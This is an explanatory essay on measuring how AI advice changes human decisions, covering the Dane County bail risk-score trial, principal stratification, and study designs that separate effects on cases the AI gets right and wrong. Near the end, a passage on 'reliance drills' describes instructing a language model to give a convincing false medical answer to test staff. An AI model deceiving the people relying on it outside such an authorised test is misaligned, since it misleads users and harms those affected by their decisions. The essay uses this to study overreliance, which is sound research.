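Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that wants to test a program for approving loans. The lender has repayment records only for applicants whom a loan officer approved. If the program would have approved someone the officer rejected, the lender can't check whether that person would have repaid.

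A further complication with bail is that the decision can change the outcome, whereas a radiologist's decision to recall a woman does not affect whether she already has cancer. A person who commits no crime while in jail may have been harmless or may have had no opportunity to commit one.

Researchers cannot avoid the problem by studying only people with signature bonds. The score influenced who received one, so the people left in the two halves of the trial would no longer be comparable. Montgomery and colleagues warned about this kind of comparison.

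### Grouping people by what they would do

Imai and colleagues used principal stratification, which groups people by what would happen under each possible decision, including those the judge did not make. With two possible decisions and one yes-or-no outcome, there are four groups.

| Group | If released | If detained | What a helpful score would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | No crime | No crime | Increase releases |
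| Preventable | Crime | No crime | Increase detentions |
| Risky | Crime | Crime | Depends on the costs of detention |
| Assumed not to exist | No crime | Crime | – |

A person's group does not depend on whether the judge saw the score, so randomisation gives both halves of the trial about the same mix of groups. The difference in detention rates between the two halves within a group is therefore an effect of showing the score.

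Researchers cannot tell which group most people belong to. Someone who is released and commits no crime must be safe, and someone who commits a crime despite detention must be risky. But a released person who commits a crime could be preventable or risky, and a detained person who does not could be safe or preventable.

Imai and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each person belongs to each group. Suppose that among people with the same age, charges and criminal history, 30% of those released commit a crime, compared with 10% of those detained. If the judge's choice among these people was unrelated to how they would behave, 70% are safe, 10% are risky and the remaining 20% are preventable. To estimate the score's effect on preventable people, the researchers compare detention rates with and without the score, weighting each person by their probability of being preventable.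 Someone with a 20% chance counts twice as much as someone with a 10% chance.

The actual analysis divided judges' decisions into a signature bond, bail of up to $1,000, and higher bail. This splits the preventable group into "easily preventable" people, whom the smaller bail would stop, and "preventable" people, whom only higher bail would stop. For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of people were safe, 6% easily preventable, 7% preventable and 20% risky.

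### What has to be true

These estimates rest on five assumptions:

- chance determined whether the judge saw the score;
- seeing the score in one case did not affect decisions in others;
- the score affected people's behaviour only through the bail decision;
- a harsher decision never caused a crime or a missed court date;
- among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision was unrelated to how they would behave.

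The case numbers make the first assumption credible. To check the second, Imai and colleagues tested whether scores shown on one day affected decisions the next day. They found no sign of an effect (*p* = 0.71), but their test could reliably detect only large effects.

The third is less secure. Associated Press (2019) reported a hearing at which a commissioner granted a signature bond and said aloud that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Madison365 dates the hearing to May 2018, during the trial. Hearing this remark probably does not affect how a defendant behaves over the following months. A more serious possibility is that the score also influenced supervision and other conditions of release, which the analysis leaves out.

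The fourth assumption fails if, for example, raising money for bail strains someone's finances enough that they commit a crime. The fifth is the hardest to accept, because judges could hear about a person's job, family and time in the area, and the researchers had no data on these. Imai and colleagues checked how much this might matter by assuming that unrecorded influences on the judge's decision and on the person's behaviour were correlated by up to 0.3. The results were largely the same, but the estimates for women became very uncertain.

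### Women, men and small numbers

Giving judges the score had little overall effect in any of the four groups when the outcome was a missed court date or any new crime. Analyzing women and men separately produced more interesting results.

Judges who saw the score seemed more likely to grant women signature bonds, whether the women were in the safe, preventable or risky group. If so, the score made judges more lenient towards women in general without helping them tell safe women from risky ones. For men, the analysis of violent crime suggested that the score led to harsher decisions for the preventable and risky groups and little change for the safe group, which is closer to what a helpful score should do. Judges were already more lenient towards women than towards men at the same estimated risk, and the score appeared to widen that gap. It had no detectable effect on the gap between white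 and non-white men.

Imai and colleagues call this evidence "potentially suggestive", and the raw counts support their caution. The share of women with signature bonds rose from 79.1% to 83.8% (+4.7 points, 95% confidence interval about −3 to +12), while the share of men fell from 73.6% to 71.8% (−1.9 points, 95% confidence interval about −6 to +3). The difference between these two changes could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.14; own calculations).

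The sample included only 400 women, and only 109 people had a recorded new violent crime. The analysis also produced 36 estimates for women alone (three outcomes times four groups times three decisions, own calculation), so a few might look notable by chance. As with the most skilled mammogram readers, the result comes from a small subgroup and needs confirmation in new data.

If harsher decisions had prevented violent crime among men, the overall rate of violent crime should have fallen slightly. Instead, it was 5.2% without the score and 6.3% with it, though chance could explain the difference (own calculations). This is weak evidence against the finding because more than 90% of people were in the safe group for violent crime, so even a real benefit would barely have changed the overall rate.

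### Comparing errors without sorting people

Ben-Michael and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first analysis, later developed a method that does not need the last two assumptions. The final version appeared in September 2025. The method is based only on what a person would do if released on a signature bond, so there are two kinds of error. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime or misses court. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither.

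False negatives are visible in the records and false positives are not. But randomisation means that the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond is the same, apart from chance, with and without the score. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, in which case researchers see the good behaviour, or needless cash bail. If the first number goes up, the second must go down by the same amount:

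**change in false positives = −(change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour)**

(The 2025 article prints this step with the sign reversed, but its final formula is correct.) The method therefore estimates how much the score changes the error rate, even though the error rate is unknown.

In the first article's counts for new crimes, signature bonds followed by no new crime rose from 52.4% of all cases to 53.1%, so false positives fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Those followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so false negatives fell by 1.1 points. The total error rate fell by about 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to +6 (own calculations).

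Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for people's characteristics, and also found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes. The 2024 version describes the estimates as relatively precise, but the unadjusted interval above is wide enough to include a meaningful improvement or a meaningful harm, so the result does not prove that the score made no difference. A separate analysis of cases with each recommendation also found no clear sign that judges who saw the score became better at overriding it correctly.

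The method makes fewer assumptions, but it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit it on cash bail. Principal stratification separates these risky people from those whose crimes cash bail would prevent, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot.

### The score and a language model without a judge

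Judges made every decision in the trial, but the recorded recommendations allow a partial comparison with decisions based on the score alone. When the recommendation was cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the follow-up data show whether the stricter recommendation was needed. When the recommendation was a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, it is unknown what the defendant would have done under a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results these unknown cases could produce, and used both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

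The score alone would have produced more false positives than the judges. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while unaided judges set it in 25% (own calculations). Whether the score's decisions are worse depends on how much a false positive counts relative to a false negative. For missed court dates, unaided judges were clearly better when a false positive counted at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

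Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to make the same decisions. It too was harsher than the judges and produced more false positives. The test was limited because the model received only the information used to calculate the score, while the judges also had the police account and the lawyers' arguments. Newer models given the full file could do better or worse.

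### The full trial

Without waiting for the results, Dane County announced in a memo that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Both statistical papers used interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report on the full trial, which confirms that judges moved towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge saw the score and 27% when the judge did not, and missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

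Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons: the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would commit a crime or miss court under a more lenient decision but not under a stricter one. If the score had raised the use of cash bail among these people by 13 percentage points, overall misconduct would have fallen by only about 0.7 points (own calculation). Crime rates can therefore stay similar even when decisions change, and they are weak evidence of whether those changes were good.

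### Whether rearrest shows that a decision was wrong

All these analyses judge bail decisions by new crimes and missed court dates, which are imperfect measures of whether a decision was right. A recorded new crime depends on police attention as well as behaviour. The 2025 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' article reflects this by defining errors by whether somebody "would not have been rearrested", whereas the 2024 version referred to committing a crime. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, cash bail for its residents will more often look justified. The Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports disproportionately high arrest rates for Black and Native American residents in Dane County. Neither those rates alone nor an evaluation based on rearrest can show how much of the disparity comes from policing and how much from offending.

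Missed court dates have similar problems. Someone who flees counts the same as someone who forgets a court date. The records can also change. Of the 1,891 people, 29.5% were recorded as missing court in the first analysis and 18% in the updated data.

Even a complete record of how defendants behaved would not show whether the judge decided well. Suppose a judge releases 100 people who each have a 20% chance of committing a crime. About 20 of these releases will count as errors, even though releasing all 100 may be the right policy for people who have not been convicted. The same problem arose in judging the dermatologists' reliance by its outcome.

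The score is meant to predict rearrest and missed court dates, so if it does not help judges anticipate them, it has failed at its purpose, whatever else a good decision requires. These measures are much weaker evidence that a score improves decisions. Even if the score had reduced errors, the county would still have needed to ask whether judges were now predicting crime or predicting arrests, and how many people it was willing to hold to prevent one missed hearing.

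## Designing and reporting a study that can show opposite effects

To look for offsetting effects, researchers should settle the AI's output on every case before anybody acts on it, as staff in Dane County did with the risk score. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the AI's output on each case, and establish the right answer without looking at that output.
2. Name the groups of cases in advance, and define what counts as a correct output.
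3. Include enough different AI errors.
4. Assign people or cases at random to aided and unaided decisions.
5. Estimate the change in accuracy in each group.
6. Test whether the changes differ between groups, and separately whether they have opposite signs.
7. Reweight the changes to the mix of correct and incorrect outputs that people will meet in use.

A correct output is harder to define when an AI gives several answers. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a 2021 trial with 22 physicians, counted the AI as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere in its list of ten. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied a program that reads ultrasound images of the bile ducts. They analysed the images where its first suggestion was wrong, and separately those where its top three were all wrong. Researchers who choose a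 definition after seeing the results can choose the one that shows the larger effect.

### How many AI errors a study needs

Suppose unaided people make 1,000 decisions and aided people make another 1,000, with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each arm of the study then has 900 decisions on AI-correct cases and 100 on AI-incorrect ones. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the unaided and aided accuracy in a group, and *n* is the number of decisions per arm in that group, the 95% margin on the change is:

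**margin = 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]**

The table gives the margins in percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, where they are widest. The right-hand column is for a study that deliberately includes more AI errors, so that the AI is wrong on half the test cases (own calculations).

| | AI wrong on 10% of test cases | AI wrong on 50% of test cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-correct cases | ±4.6 | ±6.2 |
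| AI-incorrect cases | ±13.9 | ±6.2 |
| Average, weighted to an AI that is 90% accurate | ±4.4 | ±5.6 |

If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, the study would measure the average effect fairly well but the harm from wrong outputs very poorly. A true loss of 14 points on the AI-incorrect cases would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and the loss would have to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of reaching it. Narrowing the margin of error to ±5 points would require about 770 AI-incorrect decisions per arm, or roughly 7,700 total decisions per arm if the AI is wrong on 10% of the test cases and 1,540 if it is wrong on half of them (own calculations).

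Oversampling AI errors makes the average less precise, because half the decisions then go to cases that carry only a tenth of its weight. The trade-off seems worthwhile here, since the margin of error on the average widens by about one point while the margin on AI-incorrect cases falls by more than half.

A crossover can narrow the margins further because only the decisions that change add uncertainty. If 14% change, as with the cancers in the mammogram trial, 100 pairs of decisions give a margin of about ±7 points instead of ±14 (own calculation).

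### Repeated cases and raters

All these margins hold only if every decision is independent, which is rarely true. The 1,000 decisions in each arm might come from 50 people who all judge the same 20 cases. If the AI gets two of those cases wrong, the 100 decisions on AI-incorrect cases are all reactions to the same two errors.

Suppose the effect of help varies between AI errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, because some errors are obvious and do no harm while others fool nearly everyone. If a study includes *k* different errors, this variation alone gives a margin of 1.96 × 20/√*k*, however many people take part. The margin is ±28 points for two errors, ±18 for five and about ±6 for 50. Margins from separate sources add as squares, so the ±14 from 100 decisions on two errors becomes about ±31 (own calculations, which still understate the margin for so few errors).

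Differences between people also add uncertainty when separate groups work with and without the AI. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points, these differences alone give the gap between the groups a margin of error of about ±4 points with 50 people per group. With 11 per group, the number who judged Shi and colleagues' robot tasks without help, the margin is about ±8 points (own calculations).

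An experiment on ear infections shows how much this can matter. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 images of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students, first without help and then with suggestions from a made-up AI. The suggestions were right for 18 images and wrong for three. On those three, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Based on the 777 pairs of decisions, the margin of error around this 16-point loss appears to be no more than about ±5 points, but only for these three images. For AI errors in general, it would be about ±23 points if the effect varied between errors as assumed above (own calculations).

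Statisticians usually handle repeated cases and raters with a mixed-effects model, which estimates both the effect of AI help and how much results vary between people and between cases. Wiratchawa and colleagues fitted one with a separate term for each of their 11 clinicians and each image. To detect offsetting effects, a model should also let the effect of AI help vary between people and between cases. A term for difficulty alone allows some images to be harder than others, but still assumes that the AI shifts the odds of a right answer equally on all of them.

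The model cannot make up for a small sample, though. Wiratchawa and colleagues argue that 11 people were enough because their calculation gave a very large effect size (an *f*² of 0.844, where 0.35 is conventionally large). But that figure appears to be the smallest effect that 11 people could reliably detect, which suggests that the study could have missed a smaller effect that was still large.

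### How errors in the test change people's behaviour

Participants who see the AI fail on half the cases may learn to distrust it, especially if they get feedback. The study would then underestimate overreliance on an AI that rarely fails. Some researchers avoid this by putting the errors late. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the program's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), 150 laypeople judged three criminal cases, and the AI was wrong only on the last one. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before giving their own judgement, in line with Xu and colleagues' later result.

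Putting every error at the end creates another problem, because people may behave differently late in a series whatever the AI does. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues gave 47 people 50 short biographies and asked them to work out each subject's occupation with an AI's help. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one AI error, and put the blocks in random order. This let them follow overreliance over time.

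The share of participants who agreed with the AI's wrong answer generally rose. For people who did all 50 tasks in one session without explanations, the fitted share rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Their time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10 (own calculations from the published regressions).

Zhang and colleagues suspected fatigue, so they had some participants do the blocks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Overreliance did not fall on average, and it was higher in one analysis. But these participants complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the work may not have made it less tiring. People might also trust an AI more as they get used to it, and then the rise would also occur in real work. The experiment had too few people, 47 across four conditions, to show which explanation is right, but researchers still have a reason to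 spread errors evenly, randomise their position and report overreliance by block.

A better way to include many errors is to show different participants different ones. Researchers could collect 50 AI errors and show each participant only two of them among 20 cases. Each participant would then see an AI that is 90% accurate, while the study would cover all 50 errors. This design needs more participants, since 770 AI-incorrect decisions per arm would take 385 people at two each (own calculation). If experts are too scarce for this, researchers can randomly assign some participants to a realistic error rate and others to a higher one, with some errors common to both groups. Comparing the groups on the shared errors shows how much the error rate itself changed people's reliance.

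### Assigning wrong advice at random

Real AI errors tend to fall on hard cases, and so can planted ones. Hedman and colleagues' three wrong suggestions were on images that people already found difficult, with unaided accuracy of 41% compared with 67% on the other 18. With AI help, the figures were 25% and 83%. Somebody who saw only the aided results would put the difference between right and wrong advice at 58 points, although 26 of those points were there before any advice. (The gain on the 18 images is itself uncertain, because the article's table of individual decisions implies that aided accuracy was 78%, not 83%.)

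Comparing aided with unaided accuracy within each group removes this initial gap but does not show whether wrong advice would do as much harm on easier cases. To find out, researchers can prepare both right and wrong advice for every case and, for each one, randomly assign participants to see the right advice, the wrong advice or none. They can then compare the effects of right and wrong advice on the same cases.

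Clinical researchers have tried several versions of this idea. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an early large trial, used deliberately biased AI models. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 US hospital clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to have caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

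| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps could show that a biased model was relying on an irrelevant feature, such as low bone density. They reduced the harm by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), though a moderate benefit remains possible.

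The six AI-aided cases without heatmaps show an average loss of 4.2 points only because half the predictions came from a biased model. If one in ten had come from that model, the same effects would average to a gain of about 1.5 points (own calculations). These weights are the shares of predictions from each model, not the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, since even a standard model makes mistakes. The unaided cases came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with them, but neither can easily explain a gain with one model and a loss with the other.

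Later trials gave physicians language model recommendations that contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, whose recommendations had no added errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

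That difference is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups were offered the same advice. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points across them (own calculation). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the harm would be larger still among those who read the advice. But some of the harm could also have occurred in the unaltered cases, if physicians who noticed an error stopped trusting good advice. Reporting the altered and unaltered cases separately would distinguish overreliance from lost trust.

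The Pakistani trial compared flawed advice with better advice, so it does not show whether physicians would have done better without AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) includes unaided diagnoses. Suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain.

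*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, tested a remedy for automation bias on 72 physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Readers cannot tell from the pooled score whether they rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or did both.

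Random assignment is the best way to establish that wrong advice causes harm, but it cannot measure how much harm a real system does, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own and do not fall on the same cases. A sample of the AI's real errors is better for estimating that harm. Researchers who can use only one design should choose based on whether they want to explain people's behaviour or decide whether to adopt a particular system.

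### Testing for a difference and for opposite signs

Researchers often find a significant gain on AI-correct cases and no significant change on AI-incorrect ones, and conclude that the help works only when the AI is right. This doesn't follow, because the AI-incorrect group is usually much smaller, so a real change there is easier to miss. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same mistake with groups of cancer patients and recommends an interaction test, which checks whether the effects differ. In the study with 900 and 100 decisions per arm, the margin of error on the difference between the two changes is √(4.6² + 13.9²), about ±15 points (own calculation), so a non-significant interaction test would be weak evidence that the changes are equal. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a 2026 study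 of 42 physicians, gives the same caution about its own test of whether AI help benefits senior and less senior physicians equally (*p* = 0.10).

An interaction test checks for any difference between effects, even if they differ only in size. If AI help raised accuracy by 15 points on AI-correct cases and by three on AI-incorrect ones, the test could easily find an interaction even though accuracy improved on both. In 1985, the statisticians Gail and Simon developed a test for effects that differ in direction, which they called crossover or qualitative interactions. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* also counts an effect as qualitative if a treatment helps one group and does nothing in another, so a report should state that it tested for opposite signs.

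Gail and Simon's test measures how far the estimates lie from the nearest result in which no effects have opposite signs, as *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions* (2020) explains. With two groups, the test is simple to do by hand, by dividing each change by its standard error. The result is significant at the 5% level if the changes have opposite signs and the smaller ratio, ignoring signs, is above 1.645. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial without heatmaps, the ratios are about 2.4 for the gain and 5.3 for the loss, so the result is significant (own calculation).

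The simple version assumes that the two estimates are independent. They are not independent if the same people contribute to both, or if both use the same unaided cases, as in that trial. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024) describes a version for correlated estimates, which statisticians first published in 1993.

A study can pass the test and still have too few AI errors. The regression estimates for the Wuhan medical students also pass, with a smaller ratio of about 2.1 (own calculation), but the loss probably depends on four AI mistakes. Failing the test is weak evidence that opposite effects are absent, because tests for them have low power, according to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*. An organisation worried about harm would do better to set the largest loss it could accept on AI-incorrect cases and check whether the confidence interval excludes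 a loss that large. A study with a margin of ±14 points could find no loss and still not rule out a loss of ten points.

Whether an interaction test finds a difference between groups can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds ratios. If the odds ratio is 1.5 in two groups, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in a group that starts at 50% but by only 3.1 in a group that starts at 90% (own calculation). Before any statistical adjustment, a change within a group has the same direction on both scales, so opposite effects remain opposite. Percentage points are the better choice for the main results because they can be reweighted. The statistics program SAS also uses them for the Gail–Simon test, according to SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*.

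Every extra group or form of help adds a chance of a false finding. Testing nine forms of help in two groups makes 18 comparisons. If no form of help had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold would be about 60% (own calculation, treating the tests as independent). The simplest protection is to name one main comparison in advance and label the others exploratory. If several comparisons matter equally, researchers can divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

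Researchers should also name the test in advance, because different tests can give different results on the same data. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalyses Gail and Simon's own example, where the original test gives a *p*-value of 0.088 and a newer one gives 0.040. Once a test has found opposite effects, the paper also proposes a way to identify which groups gained and which lost while limiting the risk of error across all the groups.

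### Misses, false alarms and reweighting

A study needs enough misses and enough false alarms, because AI help can change accuracy on them in opposite directions, as in the Nottingham mammogram experiment. Their proportions can also affect how people use the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with two AI models, one of which was trained on too many dengue cases. The imbalance made it harder for people to rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. People got better at this over time with the balanced model. Results from a test set with mostly misses may therefore be a poor guide to how people would use an AI that mostly raises false alarms.

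To estimate the net effect in use, researchers multiply the change in each of four groups by the share of real cases that will fall into it. Let *c* be the share of cases with the condition, *m* the share of those that the AI misses, and *f* the share of the other cases on which it raises a false alarm:

| Group | Share of real cases |
| --- | --- |
| Condition present, AI finds it | *c* × (1 − *m*) |
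| Condition present, AI misses it | *c* × *m* |
| Condition absent, AI raises a false alarm | (1 − *c*) × *f* |
| Condition absent, AI clears the case | (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*) |

If 1% of patients have a disease and the AI misses a tenth of them, misses make up 0.1% of all cases. Accuracy on those cases could fall from 60% to zero and lower the average by only 0.06 percentage points (own calculation). For rare conditions, even a correctly weighted average barely reflects changes in accuracy on misses, so a report should always give the separate changes as well.

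*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a 2020 study of an automated diagnosis system, reweighted its results by how common each disease was, because its test cases included many rare ones. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases but not how participants react to the error rate they experience, so that rate should be as realistic as the budget allows.

### When the answer depends on the user's questions

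A chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user asks, just as the liver program's prediction depended on the patches the pathologist chose. Comparing conversations in which the chatbot was right with those in which it was wrong therefore cannot isolate the effect of its advice.

Researchers can always compare people randomly assigned to use the chatbot with people assigned to work without it, as long as they pool all the cases. In a 2024 trial of this kind, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, about 25 physicians in each group worked on up to six cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. These averages could have arisen because the physicians ignored good answers, asked poor questions, or did better on some cases and worse on others. A later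 trial of GPT-4 on patient-care tasks found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Before the study starts, researchers could put each case to the chatbot 20 times, phrasing it as users typically would, and separate the cases it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Participants' behavior then can't affect which group a case is in, so the comparison with unaided people remains valid within each group.

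The drawback is that some users will get a wrong answer on a "usually right" case, and some will get a right answer on a "usually wrong" case. Suppose right answers raise accuracy by 10 points, wrong answers lower it by 20, and users get the usual kind of answer 80% of the time. The measured changes would be +4 points on "usually right" cases and −14 on "usually wrong" cases, a gap of 18 points instead of 30 (own calculation). The split would understate both effects but still show that they are opposite.

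The other option is to script the AI's answer, as the researchers in Pakistan did. This clearly measures how people respond to a known error, but it leaves out follow-up questions, which might help a user discover the mistake or make them more convinced of it. For a system that people will use in conversation, grouping the cases beforehand is probably the better main analysis, with scripted errors as a supplement. Researchers should also save the transcripts and report how often the answers people saw were wrong.

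### Drills in working systems

An experiment's results can become outdated once people have used a system for months. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people at work by secretly adding mistakes to the AI's advice. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees. A person passes by noticing and rejecting the mistake.

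The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to add, then edits the advice by hand or instructs the model to mislead. In one example, GPT-4o Mini was told to give a convincing false answer and attributed an unusual heart sound to the wrong heart condition. The organisation next assesses the risk, runs the drill and corrects any harm. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing people afterwards and warning or training those who accepted the mistake. They would not run drills during emergencies or on live nuclear command systems, for which only a dedicated training environment is safe.

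Drills may also make staff anxious, or lead them to rely too little on the AI or switch to an AI tool that nobody monitors. Somebody who rejects everything the AI suggests will pass a drill, so an organisation should also record how often the same people accept correct advice. It should collect some unaided decisions on similar cases too, because Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Their paper is a proposal and offers no evidence that drills reduce overreliance.

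### What to report

Reporting guidelines for medical AI studies already cover errors. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, researchers should describe any analysis of the AI's performance errors and how they identified the errors, or justify not doing one. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical evaluations, they should report significant errors and malfunctions, and how far users agreed with the AI's recommendations. A study could satisfy both guidelines without reporting how accurate people were with and without the AI's help on the cases the AI got wrong.

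The table below shows how a report could present those results, using an invented study of 100 cases with ten unaided and ten aided decisions on each. The AI is right on half the test cases but will be right on 90% of cases in use. The 95% confidence intervals ignore clustering, which a real report should allow for.

| Group | Cases | Unaided | Aided | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
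| **AI-correct** | 50 | 375/500 (75%) | 405/500 (81%) | +6 (1 to 11) |
| Condition present | 25 | 190/250 (76%) | 210/250 (84%) | +8 (1 to 15) |
| Condition absent | 25 | 185/250 (74%) | 195/250 (78%) | +4 (−3 to 11) |
| **AI-incorrect** | 50 | 300/500 (60%) | 200/500 (40%) | −20 (−26 to −14) |
| AI missed the condition | 25 | 150/250 (60%) | 80/250 (32%) | −28 (−36 to −20) |
| AI raised a false alarm | 25 | 150/250 (60%) | 120/250 (48%) | −12 (−21 to −3) |
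| **Test-set average** | 100 | 67.5% | 60.5% | −7 (−11 to −3) |
| **Expected in use** | – | 73.5% | 76.9% | +3.4 (−1 to 8) |

The changes on AI-correct and AI-incorrect cases differ by 26 points (18 to 34), and the test for opposite signs is significant (*p* ≈ 0.01). The last row assumes that, in actual use, the condition is present in half of the AI-correct cases and half of the AI-incorrect cases. A reader who saw only the test-set average would think the AI was harmful, and a reader who saw only the last row could not tell whether it had any effect.

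Alongside the table, a report should state:

- how and when the researchers fixed the AI's outputs and the right answers;
- how many different AI errors of each type the study included, and where they came from;
- how often the AI was wrong for each participant, and what participants knew about its accuracy;
- how the analysis allowed for repeated cases and raters;
- which groups and tests the researchers chose before seeing the results;
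- where the accuracy and case mix used for reweighting came from.
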